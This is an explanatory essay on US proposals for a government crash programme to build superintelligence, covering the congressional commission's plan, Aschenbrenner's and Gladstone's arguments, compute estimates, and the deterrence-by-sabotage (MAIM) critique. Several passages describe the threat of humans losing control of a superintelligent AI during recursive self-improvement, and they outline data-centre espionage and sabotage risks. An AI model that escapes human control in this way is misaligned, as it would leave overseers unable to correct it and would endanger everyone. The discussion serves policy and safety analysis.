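# The Case Against a Manhattan Project for Superintelligence, and the Alternatives of Nonproliferation and Chip Tracking

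## What a crash programme for superintelligence would be

A crash programme for superintelligence is a government effort to build the most capable form of artificial intelligence (AI) before any rival state does. In November 2024, a commission of the US Congress proposed one modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The term *national project* covers any plan in which a government leads, centrally funds and guards the work, with the aim of getting there first. Supporters think that the United States must not come second to China. Opponents think that rivals would sabotage the project, or that the race would endanger the country that ran it. They have proposed other policies, including tracking AI chips and keeping dangerous models away from terrorists.

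### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all of them. Politicians and journalists often use the two terms interchangeably. This is misleading because AGI would give a country something like an unlimited supply of skilled staff, while superintelligence might, on some accounts, give it an advantage that even nuclear-armed rivals could not counter.

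Companies make these systems by training, in which computers adjust the numbers inside a model, often for months, until it performs well. Training runs on AI chips, processors that do many calculations in parallel. The US firm Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures them. Data centres house the chips with their power supply and cooling, and the largest hold tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Training produces a file of numbers called the model weights, and anyone who has that file can run and alter the model. Much of the debate about spying, sabotage and proliferation stems from the fact that a data centre is hard to hide and impossible to carry off, while a thief can copy the weights.

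Intelligence recursion is fully autonomous AI research in which many AI systems design the next generation. Once a model can do the whole job of an AI researcher, a laboratory can run thousands of copies at once, limited mainly by its supply of chips. The copies design a better model, the laboratory runs thousands of copies of that one, and the cycle repeats, perhaps faster each time. If the process works this way, a lead of a few months could grow into a very large one. The speed is uncertain because experiments would still take chips and time, but the possibility explains why some people in Washington think of AI as a race that can be won.

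### The original Manhattan Project

The US Army took charge of the atomic bomb work in 1942 and put General Leslie Groves in command. The project enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and produced plutonium at Hanford, Washington. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, that designed the bombs. Groves kept the parts of the project separate, so most of its more than 100,000 workers did not know what they were making.

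The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in all. The Congressional Research Service estimates that it took about 0.4% of US gross domestic product in its peak year. The same share today would be somewhat over $120 billion. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent well over twice that on capital projects in 2025, so spending alone would not distinguish a national project from what private firms already do.

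The Manhattan Project stayed secret from Germany and Japan but not from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed details of the plutonium bomb to Moscow, and Soviet scientists tested a close copy in August 1949.

### The Commission's recommendation

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in 2000 to report each year on how trade with China affects national security. The Commission's role is only advisory. Its twelve members voted unanimously to approve the *2024 Report to Congress*. The first of the report's 32 recommendations is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and ..." artificial general intelligence (AGI).

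They defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and added that these "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". These descriptions conflict, because a system as good as a capable human is AGI in the usual sense, while one that beats the best human at everything is close to superintelligence. Congress could not tell from this wording which one it would be funding.

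The commissioners asked Congress to give the executive branch broad authority, and funding, to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also asked it to direct the secretary of defense to give items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the higher of two grades in the Defense Priorities and Allocations System. Suppliers, such as makers of chips or electrical transformers, would then have to fill the project's rated orders before ordinary commercial ones.

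So the Commission kept the wartime project's urgency, public money and priority access to scarce materials, but proposed no secret sites or single commander. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who put the idea to the others, said in an interview for Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies, and noted that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had also relied on industry. He said of the details, "We sort of left that to the executive branch." The comparison is partly fair, since the chemical company DuPont built and ran the Hanford reactors under contract. But the government owned those plants and decided what they made, whereas the Commission left open who would own the models or decide how to train them.

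It also set no conditions on safety. When Axios raised the worry that humans could lose control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged "risks along the way" and said the capability would be better in American hands than in the Chinese government's. His answer did not address whether anyone could control AGI.

### How people received it

When the proposal appeared, every AI policy researcher's phone lit up at once, according to *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*, a post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. Critics first attacked the evidence behind the proposal. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", but the commissioners cited nothing to show that Beijing had a comparable programme. Their full report runs to nearly 800 pages and mentions AGI only in the passages that recommend building it. Some critics recalled the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when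 American politicians warned of a Soviet missile lead that turned out not to exist.

China's published plans look more like industrial policy than a race for AGI. The State Council's 2017 AI plan aimed for world leadership by 2030, but its target for the size of the industry, one trillion yuan, was not far from ordinary market forecasts. This evidence is also weak, because the plan predates modern language models and a government with a secret programme would be unlikely to reveal it in a published plan.

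The USCC found that the United States led in computing power and AI models, and that it and like-minded countries had the advantage in advanced chips, while China was making rapid progress. Those findings support vigilance but do not establish that there was a race for AGI.

Kuiken's reasoning did not depend on such proof. According to Axios, Kuiken had told the other commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies to tell them that China was further ahead than anyone had thought. Kuiken repeated the point when the interviewer asked about DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose model R1 had come close to the best American systems in January 2025. R1 was good evidence of what Chinese engineers could do, but much weaker evidence of a state crash programme, since a private firm had built it.

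The report also contains plain mistakes. It referred several times to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed (OpenAI launched ChatGPT with a model called GPT-3.5), and described OpenAI, which is a company, as "a closed model". These mistakes don't affect the strategic argument, which needs only the premise that AGI would matter enormously. But they suggest that nobody with technical knowledge read the draft closely, which is troubling in a document whose top recommendation was a wartime-style mobilisation.

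### Where the idea stands in December 2026

The Commission's attention seems to have shifted. The USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission’s 2025 Recommendations* (2025) opens with a proposal to merge the offices that enforce export controls and sanctions. The commissioners still used the language of racing, but now put quantum technology first. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) reported that they urged a sweeping initiative to keep the United States ahead in quantum technology and AI.

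In *Two Loops* (March 2026), the USCC's research working group described a Chinese strategy that looks quite unlike a sprint to AGI. By the group's account, China spreads open AI models through its factories, collects industrial data from them, and uses the data to strengthen its manufacturing. The group warned that even successful controls on the computing power used for training might not stop this. If that is right, a national project aimed at AGI would not address part of the competition.

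The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) came out on November 18, with Kuiken now vice chair. One chapter covers China's bid to control the whole chain of AI technology, from silicon wafers to model weights. The summary in Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) describes two proposals on AI. One would introduce independent security reviews and expiring permits for Chinese open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) in sensitive uses such as critical infrastructure. The other would require exporters of advanced AI chips to China to certify that their sales do not crowd out American needs. The summary does not mention a crash programme for AGI. A news item about thirty recommendations is weak evidence that the Commission has dropped the idea, but it is clearly no longer the most prominent proposal. The emphasis is now on denying China the means to develop advanced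 AI. Stan (2026), in *US commission says China’s military is seeking Nvidia’s most advanced chips*, reported the Commission's finding that export controls are keeping the Chinese military behind.

Neither Congress nor the White House has publicly created a national project to build AGI or superintelligence. The nearest thing is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order compares the mission's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's and puts the Department of Energy, whose laboratories include Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, in the lead. The department is to combine its supercomputers and the government's scientific data in one platform, train AI models for science on it, and use AI agents to test hypotheses and automate experiments. In December 2025 it announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic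 and Nvidia.

The Genesis Mission resembles the Manhattan Project in its central direction and choice of institutions, but its purpose is different. It applies AI to problems in energy, physics, medicine and security, and the order does not set AGI as a goal. Companies still build the most capable general models with their own money and in their own data centres. A suspicious rival might still wonder whether such a platform could one day be used for another purpose, especially since the order itself compares the mission to the Manhattan Project.

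The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of September 29, 2026, also leaves the companies in charge. Its name is misleading because the administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Trump had instructed federal agencies to do the same, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia took part in the White House meeting, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), and the accord's voluntary safety commitments cover internal controls, independent audits and oversight by company boards. The administration was considering whether to make them legally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also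 backed a rapid expansion of data centres and planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, The Straits Times reported.

A few days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reported that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it and that its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Despite its name, the force is a panel of senior officials, which is some way from a laboratory with a budget and chips. Congress has not created a crash programme either. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, described Congress and the president as "far from consensus" on the government's role in AI, and called for a new bipartisan commission to develop a consensus.

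American policy at the end of 2026 is therefore to encourage a private race, and the national project under debate has not been started. The Commission and other advocates hold that China will pursue AGI whatever Washington does, and that the government should ensure that the United States wins. Some critics accept that superintelligence would bring enormous power, and so expect rivals to sabotage any attempt to monopolise it, a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Other critics think that a race would make war or the loss of human control over AI more likely even without sabotage, and many of them would prefer to seek restraint on both sides. Advocates answer that restraint requires trust that does not exist. Much of this disagreement is about facts: whether a rival would notice the project in time, whether it would then dare to attack, and whether the winner's lead would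 last.

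## The case for a US-led project

The best-known argument for a national project, Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, predates the Commission's proposal. He published the 165-page series of essays on where AI was heading in June 2024. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control systems smarter than humans. He also had money at stake, since he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI, as Axios noted in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the firm Gladstone AI examined how a government-backed project could work and what might make it fail.

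Their shared argument runs as follows:

1. Superintelligence is near, and may well arrive by about 2030.
2. Whoever builds it first gains a decisive advantage, meaning a lead so large that even nuclear-armed rivals could not resist.
3. An authoritarian rival, above all China, could get there first and would probably use that advantage against other countries and its own people.
4. Private laboratories cannot keep their secrets from a determined state.
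5. Therefore the US government must secure the work and lead it.

### The first three premises

Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He extrapolated trends in computing power and training methods, and assumed AI would then take over AI research. On his timeline in *The Project*, the government steps in between late 2026 and 2028, and superintelligence exists by 2030. Employees of the leading laboratories told Harris and Harris in February 2025 that AI already wrote up to half of their code, and they expected it to write three quarters by the end of the year. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, so the trend was real. But research involves more than writing code, and the step from AGI to superintelligence remains a projection.

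Aschenbrenner supported the second premise with the example of the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, which was well dug in and at least as large as the US-led coalition's force. The coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead and won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argued that billions of AI scientists could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years might give as great an advantage as the coalition had. He thought such a lead would be enough even against nuclear weapons. Better sensors could find submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile.

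The Gulf War supports only part of Aschenbrenner's argument. Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and his account of how to disarm a nuclear power depends on technology that does not exist.

Although the third premise might suggest otherwise, Aschenbrenner wrote that he did not know the intentions of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). He based his case on what a dictator with superintelligence could do. A ruler whose soldiers and police were obedient machines would have no reason to fear a coup or a popular uprising, so a dictatorship could become permanent. Harris and Harris added that such a ruler could tax an automated economy and would no longer need the population.

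Aschenbrenner also thought that China could catch up. By his estimate, Chinese-made AI chips gave only two to three times less performance per dollar than Nvidia's, and in a decade China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the entire United States has. American labs were well ahead in algorithms, which determine how much a company gets out of its chips, but he expected China to close that gap by theft.

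### The evidence on spying and sabotage

The two main things worth stealing from an AI company are its model weights and its knowledge of how to train models efficiently. The weights can run to terabytes, but AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes copying them as trivial for anyone with unrestricted access. Laboratory researchers told Harris and Harris that a single insight could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could pass it to another in a ten-minute conversation. The research institute RAND considers such insights far harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads.

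Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 people over a twelve-month investigation, including AI researchers and executives, intelligence professionals, former state hackers and builders of data centres. In November 2024 they toured a data centre worth about $2 billion with former special forces operators, who assessed it as saboteurs would. One operator judged that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component. When asked how long repairs would take, the site's head of security answered, "A year? Six months at least." Perrigo reports in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that Harris and Harris redacted the method, along with much else, but said the full version had circulated in the White House.

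Harris and Harris also found weaknesses in the supply of parts. Every server has a small chip called a baseboard management controller, which monitors temperature and power and keeps working when the server is off. An attacker who controls this chip gains privileged access to the server. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70% of these chips, and Harris and Harris expected China to target it. Most American transformer substations contain Chinese-made components that could serve as back doors. Harris and Harris also watched a demonstration in which hackers worked out the architecture of a small AI model from its hardware's power consumption alone.

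Their account of the laboratories comes mostly from insiders. A former OpenAI researcher described two flaws that together would have let someone reach and copy some of the company's most valuable model weights, and said that management left both unaddressed for months after colleagues reported them. A researcher also repeated a joke from inside one laboratory that it was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on everything. The Washington Times (2024) reported that an earlier Gladstone investigation had found people running experiments on laptops without proper supervision.

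The sabotage findings are the stronger part of this evidence because they come from a site visit and the security chief's own estimate of the damage. The claim that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading laboratory rests on former officials' judgment and a few public cases, such as that of a former Google engineer who passed AI trade secrets to Chinese firms. Insiders also told Harris and Harris that foreign states were regularly stealing model weights, but the public version does not identify which models were stolen or who stole them.

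Advocates also repeat one another's claims, which makes the evidence look broader than it is. War on the Rocks (2025) described the laboratories as "the security equivalent of swiss cheese" and cited Gladstone's findings. The phrase comes from the investor Marc Andreessen, whom Aschenbrenner had quoted a year earlier in *Lock Down the Labs*. Andreessen said he was assuming that China downloads American research every night. A capable state could probably steal from these companies if it tried hard, but it is much less clear how much China has actually taken.

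### Whether companies could fix this themselves

Companies could certainly improve on their 2024 security. Aschenbrenner pointed to trading firms, which keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour. But he thought commercial incentives would stop AI companies from going far enough. A firm whose security measures slow its research by 10% falls behind its American competitors, although the country would be better off if every firm accepted the delay. One security expert told him that even after an all-out private effort, China could probably steal the weights if it made this its top priority. The expert thought only something like a government project could reduce the chance of theft to below 10%.

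Unlike a company, a state can subject staff to intrusive vetting, imprison people who leak, and draw on intelligence about foreign methods. A specialist told Harris and Harris that building defences against most of a leading cyber power's ordinary operations would take at least 18 months to two years. Stopping that power's highest-priority operations would almost certainly require new data centres, because some protections have to be built in from the start.

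This is a good argument for government protection but a weaker one for government leadership, because officials can guard a company without running it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), agreed that no company could defend itself alone, but proposed designating AI as critical infrastructure, sharing information about threats and funding security research. None of these measures requires a national project. Government control also does not guarantee secrecy, as Soviet spying at Los Alamos showed.

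### Command and the value of a lead

Aschenbrenner and the Harrises gave two further reasons for the government to lead. One is that if superintelligence is the strongest weapon in existence, the chief executive of a private company that builds it will have something like a private nuclear arsenal. Aschenbrenner thought it plausible that such a person could overthrow the US government. The special governance structures of AI laboratories "collapsed the first time they were tested," whereas courts, elections and generals' habit of refusing illegal orders have restrained American governments for two centuries.

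The other reason is that a large lead would leave time for safety. Researchers do not know how to ensure that an AI system far smarter than people will do what people intend. Aschenbrenner expected the danger to be greatest during an intelligence recursion, when the people in charge would have little time to decide whether to trust each new model. It might then be prudent to stop for six months, or to move a large share of the chips from making models stronger to making them safe. A team with a two-year lead can do this and still finish first, but if its lead were only two months, it would probably press on.

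Each company in a race expects a competitor to overtake it if it pauses, so the least cautious firm can set the pace for all of them. Merging the laboratories would end the domestic race. Good security would then hold back foreign rivals, who could otherwise copy an AI system able to do AI research and use it to start their own recursive self-improvement. The project could use its lead to improve safety, or, in Aschenbrenner's phrase, "cash in" parts of it.

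He had little hope for a treaty, because either side could gain so much by secretly breaking it. He proposed that the United States first make its victory certain and then offer China a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and give it a share of the peaceful benefits, and China would accept nonproliferation and safety rules.

Harris and Harris also wanted a long lead but were less sure that anyone should use it to build superintelligence. They spoke to twelve current or former researchers at leading laboratories, who typically put the chance of losing control of a superintelligence between 10% and 80%. They therefore wanted the project to favour narrow tools that would hold China back, at least until the project's leaders were confident they could control broader ones. Better intelligence on China's progress might allow the United States to decide against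 building superintelligence at all.

A secure lead would make a pause possible, which is the most attractive part of the case. Officials would still have to choose to pause, perhaps while intelligence reports warned that China was catching up. Aschenbrenner imagined this dilemma and admitted he was not confident that a government would handle it well. The plan is also in tension with itself, because pooling the country's chips would bring the dangerous stage sooner and leave safety researchers less time beforehand.

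Harris and Harris wanted the project to secure a US lead by disrupting Chinese AI efforts as well as speeding up American work. The disruption would begin on the project's first day and use some of the national security agencies' strongest capabilities. They accepted that this could lead to escalation, but argued that the present course carried the same risk, since rivals would respond to any laboratory that came close to superintelligence.

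### What a project would consist of

The project's main facility would be a new data centre in a remote area, where spies would find it harder to get close and an attack would harm fewer people. Harris and Harris estimated that gas turbines could quickly supply 3 to 5 gigawatts at one site if the government waived environmental rules. That is enough to run about two million of Nvidia's H100 chips, at least ten times the computing power they believed any single site had in January 2025. Department of Energy officials had told them that nobody could assemble more than one gigawatt in one place over the next couple of years, but Harris and Harris guessed that the officials were counting only low-carbon sources.

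Chips are a harder problem because their manufacture depends so heavily on Taiwan. TSMC's plant in Arizona could in principle make the silicon for 11.5 million H100s a year if it made nothing else. But H100s also need advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, and nearly all of TSMC's capacity for that was in Taiwan. Harris and Harris recommended purchase guarantees to bring packaging to the United States.

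Aschenbrenner imagined a core team of a few hundred researchers, working in secure rooms under constant monitoring. Recruiting them securely would be difficult. A senior researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half of the researchers at leading laboratories were born abroad, and that many were Chinese nationals. China's security services pressure people abroad through relatives in China, but excluding everyone with such ties would deprive the project of some of its best scientists. Harris and Harris proposed having private firms do faster background checks, and expanding the scheme that US national laboratories already use to employ foreigners.

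They thought that the Department of Energy would probably have to own the project, because it has experience with supercomputers, secure infrastructure and nonproliferation. Most of the specialists they consulted, including some inside government, doubted that the department could manage the daily work. Their plan therefore had companies do the technical work while officials supervised and closely monitored security, control of the AI and the chain of command. Private investors would keep paying for more capable models and share the profits from any that the project could safely sell. The government would pay for security, safety research and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund.

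The chain of command is the least developed part of the design. Harris and Harris wanted several leaders to approve any major training run, with one of them responsible for raising the risk of losing control of the AI. They also wanted overseers to talk directly to researchers instead of relying on the researchers' managers. Aschenbrenner suggested that the Senate confirm the project's key officials, noting that most of Congress had not known about the original Manhattan Project. Both proposals borrowed from the control of nuclear weapons, but an officer with a nuclear weapon decides whether to launch it and at what target, while the operator of a superintelligence could ask it for almost anything.

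### How much computing power it could gather

The most detailed public estimate of how large such a project could be comes from the research group Epoch AI. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) asked what would happen if the government pooled the country's private AI chips and spent as large a share of national income as earlier crash programmes did. The Apollo programme took about 0.8% of national income at its peak, twice the Manhattan Project's share. Spending 0.8% today would come to about $244 billion a year.

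Researchers measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that a computer performs. Berg and Ho took three years of spending at the Apollo rate and a training run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. An H100 performs about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second for each dollar of its price. This gives:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

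The factor of 0.8 is the share of the money spent on hardware. The bracket adds up the three years, with chip performance per dollar rising 30% each year. The 0.4 accounts for time chips spend waiting, and the final 2 accounts for a less precise number format that doubles their speed.

As a check, Berg and Ho also extended the trend in Nvidia's sales to American customers, which gave the equivalent of 27 million H100s and a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Their main estimate is 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about 500 times the largest run when they wrote and 10,000 times the one that produced GPT-4 in 2023. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* had estimated that data-centre campuses of the size companies were discussing for 2030 could support runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP without a national project. Berg and Ho estimate that a project would bring growth in computing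 power forward by about two years, roughly one of which would come from putting existing chips under one organisation.

They put the power requirement at 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption, and thought that new gas plants already planned for 2027 could cover it. This looks optimistic. They assumed that chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year and multiplied the chips' power draw by the 40% utilisation rate, although a chip still uses a good deal of electricity while waiting for data. Without the utilisation adjustment, the requirement would be about 18.5 gigawatts, roughly twice the planned gas capacity.

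Berg and Ho listed other reasons for doubt. A war over Taiwan could cut off the chip supply, and engineers usually need a series of smaller trial runs before a very large one. They also did not account for the effect of such large orders on prices. Nobody has started a national project, so the 2027 date no longer fits their assumption of three years' spending, but their estimate of how much faster than the companies a project could go may still hold.

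Others expected the project to cost more. Harris and Harris noted that the big cloud companies were set to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, and thought a project with proper security would cost significantly more than that each year. Aschenbrenner wrote of trillions of dollars.

### Nationalisation, contracts or a coalition

Under full nationalisation, the government would own the laboratories and employ their staff. Some people in the industry have supported this. During Gladstone's earlier investigation, a researcher took Jeremie Harris aside on a laboratory tour and asked Gladstone to recommend it. Some other supporters care little about beating China. Ackerman (2026) argued in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that a weapon of mass destruction cannot be left to oligarchs.

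Neither Aschenbrenner nor the Harrises insisted on nationalisation. Aschenbrenner allowed that literal nationalisation might happen, but expected something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, in which the laboratories "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) merge and work under contract. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* therefore overstated how settled the plan was in describing it as the largest peacetime industrial nationalisation in American history. Aschenbrenner also observed that a contracting arrangement would be unusually private for a weapon of mass destruction, since American companies may make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a complete one. The Harrises likewise thought a public-private partnership was the realistic choice. It would keep the companies' speed and investors, but leave the government dependent on firms whose security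 and candour the Harrises had criticised at length.

Aschenbrenner also wanted a coalition of democracies. His model was the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' atomic work and promised not to use the bomb against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. Britain would contribute Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea would contribute their parts of the chip supply chain, and NATO members would contribute their industry. The allies could also check how Washington used superintelligence. A wider group of countries, including some that are not democracies, would receive peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects. The drawback of a coalition is that more governments would hold the secrets. For example, Klaus Fuchs, the Soviet spy at Los Alamos, came there with the British mission.

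## The argument that rivals would detect and sabotage the project

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang agree with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence could bring enormous power, and they think rivals would therefore not let the United States finish building it. Their paper *Superintelligence Strategy* came out in March 2025, four months after the Commission proposed its crash programme. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies data for training models.

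They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD). Under MAD, either superpower could have destroyed the other even after suffering a nuclear attack, so neither dared to launch one.

### The strategies they reject

Supporters of a hands-off strategy want no restrictions on AI developers, chips or models, and they oppose compulsory tests of whether a model could help someone make weapons. They would also let American companies sell chips to any buyer and publish the weights of advanced models, arguing that AI helps defenders more than attackers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang find this incoherent as a security policy, because the same people who warn that regulation would let China win would sell China chips. Hendrycks also disputed the claim about defenders in the podcast interview *Dan Hendrycks on National Security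 in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), saying that attackers have the advantage in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

A voluntary moratorium would halt AI development, either at once or when tests find a dangerous ability such as advanced hacking. The three authors object that militaries want those abilities. Governments that signed a treaty but could not check on each other would each suspect the others of continuing in secret, and would continue themselves. The authors' plan would also delay superintelligence, perhaps for years, but it would rely on the threat of sabotage rather than on promises.

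The third strategy is a single project that aims for a monopoly on advanced AI. An international consortium could run it, much as the Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put atomic energy under international control, but the paper discusses this version only briefly because few policymakers have shown interest. It focuses on the Commission's plan, which it describes as a compound in the American desert. The government would use the Defense Production Act to direct chips there, and many of the researchers would have to be Chinese nationals.

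The Commission never proposed a compound, and the idea of one is closer to the remote site that Harris and Harris had in mind. The difference matters because the sabotage argument relies heavily on how visible and vulnerable the project would be. The argument is strong against one enormous site but weaker against contracts with companies that already run many data centres.

### The argument step by step

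The reasoning against a monopoly project has seven steps:

1. A state that built superintelligence and kept control of it could threaten its rivals' survival.
2. A state that built superintelligence and lost control of it would endanger everyone, including its rivals.
3. Rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop the project, whichever outcome they expect.
4. They could detect it, because it would need vast data centres and hundreds of top researchers.
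5. They could also disable it, by means that range from hacking to missiles.
6. They will therefore threaten to sabotage the project, and will do so if it goes ahead.
7. A rational state will foresee this and not try.

The first step depends on what superintelligence could do to nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that AI might help find missile submarines or design a missile defence that works, a view Aschenbrenner shares. He said that anyone who expects superintelligence to leave the balance of power unchanged is betting that no such breakthroughs remain. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) adds that the speed at which the leading state could invent and field new weapons matters more than any single weapon.

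The argument requires only that a rival's leaders take the possibility seriously. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that fear of a first strike, even if unjustified, could make states quick to strike in a crisis. American assurances would probably not remove that fear. Hendrycks and Khoja note that Russia would take no comfort from a promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) starts from the same worry about preventive conflict and examines how Washington might make such promises believable.

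The first step also depends on intelligence recursion, because a rival would have much less to fear if the leading state were only slightly ahead. In a rough illustration he gave Frazier, Hendrycks supposed that OpenAI, which had perhaps 200 researchers at the time, could run 100,000 copies of a world-class AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. That would be equivalent to ten million researchers, or 50,000 times the original workforce, though the supply of chips would still limit what the copies could do.

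The second step makes the case stronger than one about dominance alone, because it gives even a government that fully trusted American intentions reason to worry. Hendrycks pointed out that the three most-cited AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, all think people might lose control of a recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja expect even allies of the state attempting one to be gravely concerned. AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy*, the Center for AI Safety's own summary, presents the two steps as a dilemma in which rivals are in danger whether the state keeps control or loses it.

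When advocates of a national project make superintelligence sound more decisive, they also imply that rivals have a stronger motive to sabotage the project. Aschenbrenner can't easily play down that motive without also weakening his reason for racing.

*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME essay that accompanied the paper, reverses the roles to make the motive easier for Americans to see. It asks readers to suppose that Beijing had overtaken the American laboratories and was about to start a recursion. The essay argues that Washington might rationally threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres, and that Xi Jinping would react the same way to an American project, as would Vladimir Putin, who has little chance of getting there first. The comparison is persuasive about motive but shows less about what a government would risk, since a country can feel threatened and still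 decide that an attack is too dangerous.

Hendrycks told Frazier that nobody could hide a trillion-dollar data centre from satellites, and that people would notice if several hundred top researchers went missing. He described the American companies as "basically an open book" to China, the same weakness that Aschenbrenner and the Harrises wanted the government to fix. But satellites can show the size of a data centre, not what is being trained inside it, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* treats this as a bigger difficulty than Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge.

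*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar standoff, which it calls the "Threat of Sabotage" regime, and says this may be the default if sabotage is easy enough. States might then choose to avoid provocative projects without anyone carrying out an attack. The ease of sabotage matters because a threat that rivals could not carry out would give states no reason to stop.

### The escalation ladder

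Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call attacks on a rival's AI project "maiming attacks" and arrange them on an escalation ladder, from mildest to most severe. Spying is at the bottom. Next is covert sabotage, in which a state causes a project to produce a disappointing model without revealing that anyone interfered. Above that are open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them, followed by physical attacks on the same targets. At the top are wider hostilities, including large-scale attacks on many data centres and threats to things unrelated to AI.

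The authors' main example of covert sabotage is Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment programme. Hendrycks and Khoja also compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear development. These cases show that states attack programmes they fear. But Iran could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China both could.

*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states improve their ability to disrupt AI projects by cyberattack, so that any conflict stays at a low level of escalation. It says physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. Cyberattacks would kill fewer people and do less diplomatic damage than missiles. Training runs also go wrong for ordinary reasons, so the victim might not recognise an attack.

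That secrecy helps a state that only wants to slow its rival, but it does little to deter the rival, because a government cannot learn from an attack it mistakes for a software fault. The authors accept that each side's readiness to attack must be common knowledge. In practice, a state would have to advertise that it could sabotage a project while hiding how.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, extends the escalation ladder to include possible nuclear attacks on AI infrastructure, but considers the severe steps far less likely than cyberattacks.

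### Why they think hardening would fail

Hardening means protecting data centres and laboratories against spying, cyberattack and physical attack. Harris and Harris wanted the government to start at once. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think it would take too long, cost too much and still leave the project exposed.

Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles, so a state that wanted real protection would have to build deep underground. The authors estimate that this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, adding several years. It would also push the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars, leaving less money for chips. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would be a hard engineering problem, and if the project later needed ten times as many chips, enlarging the site would be prohibitively difficult.

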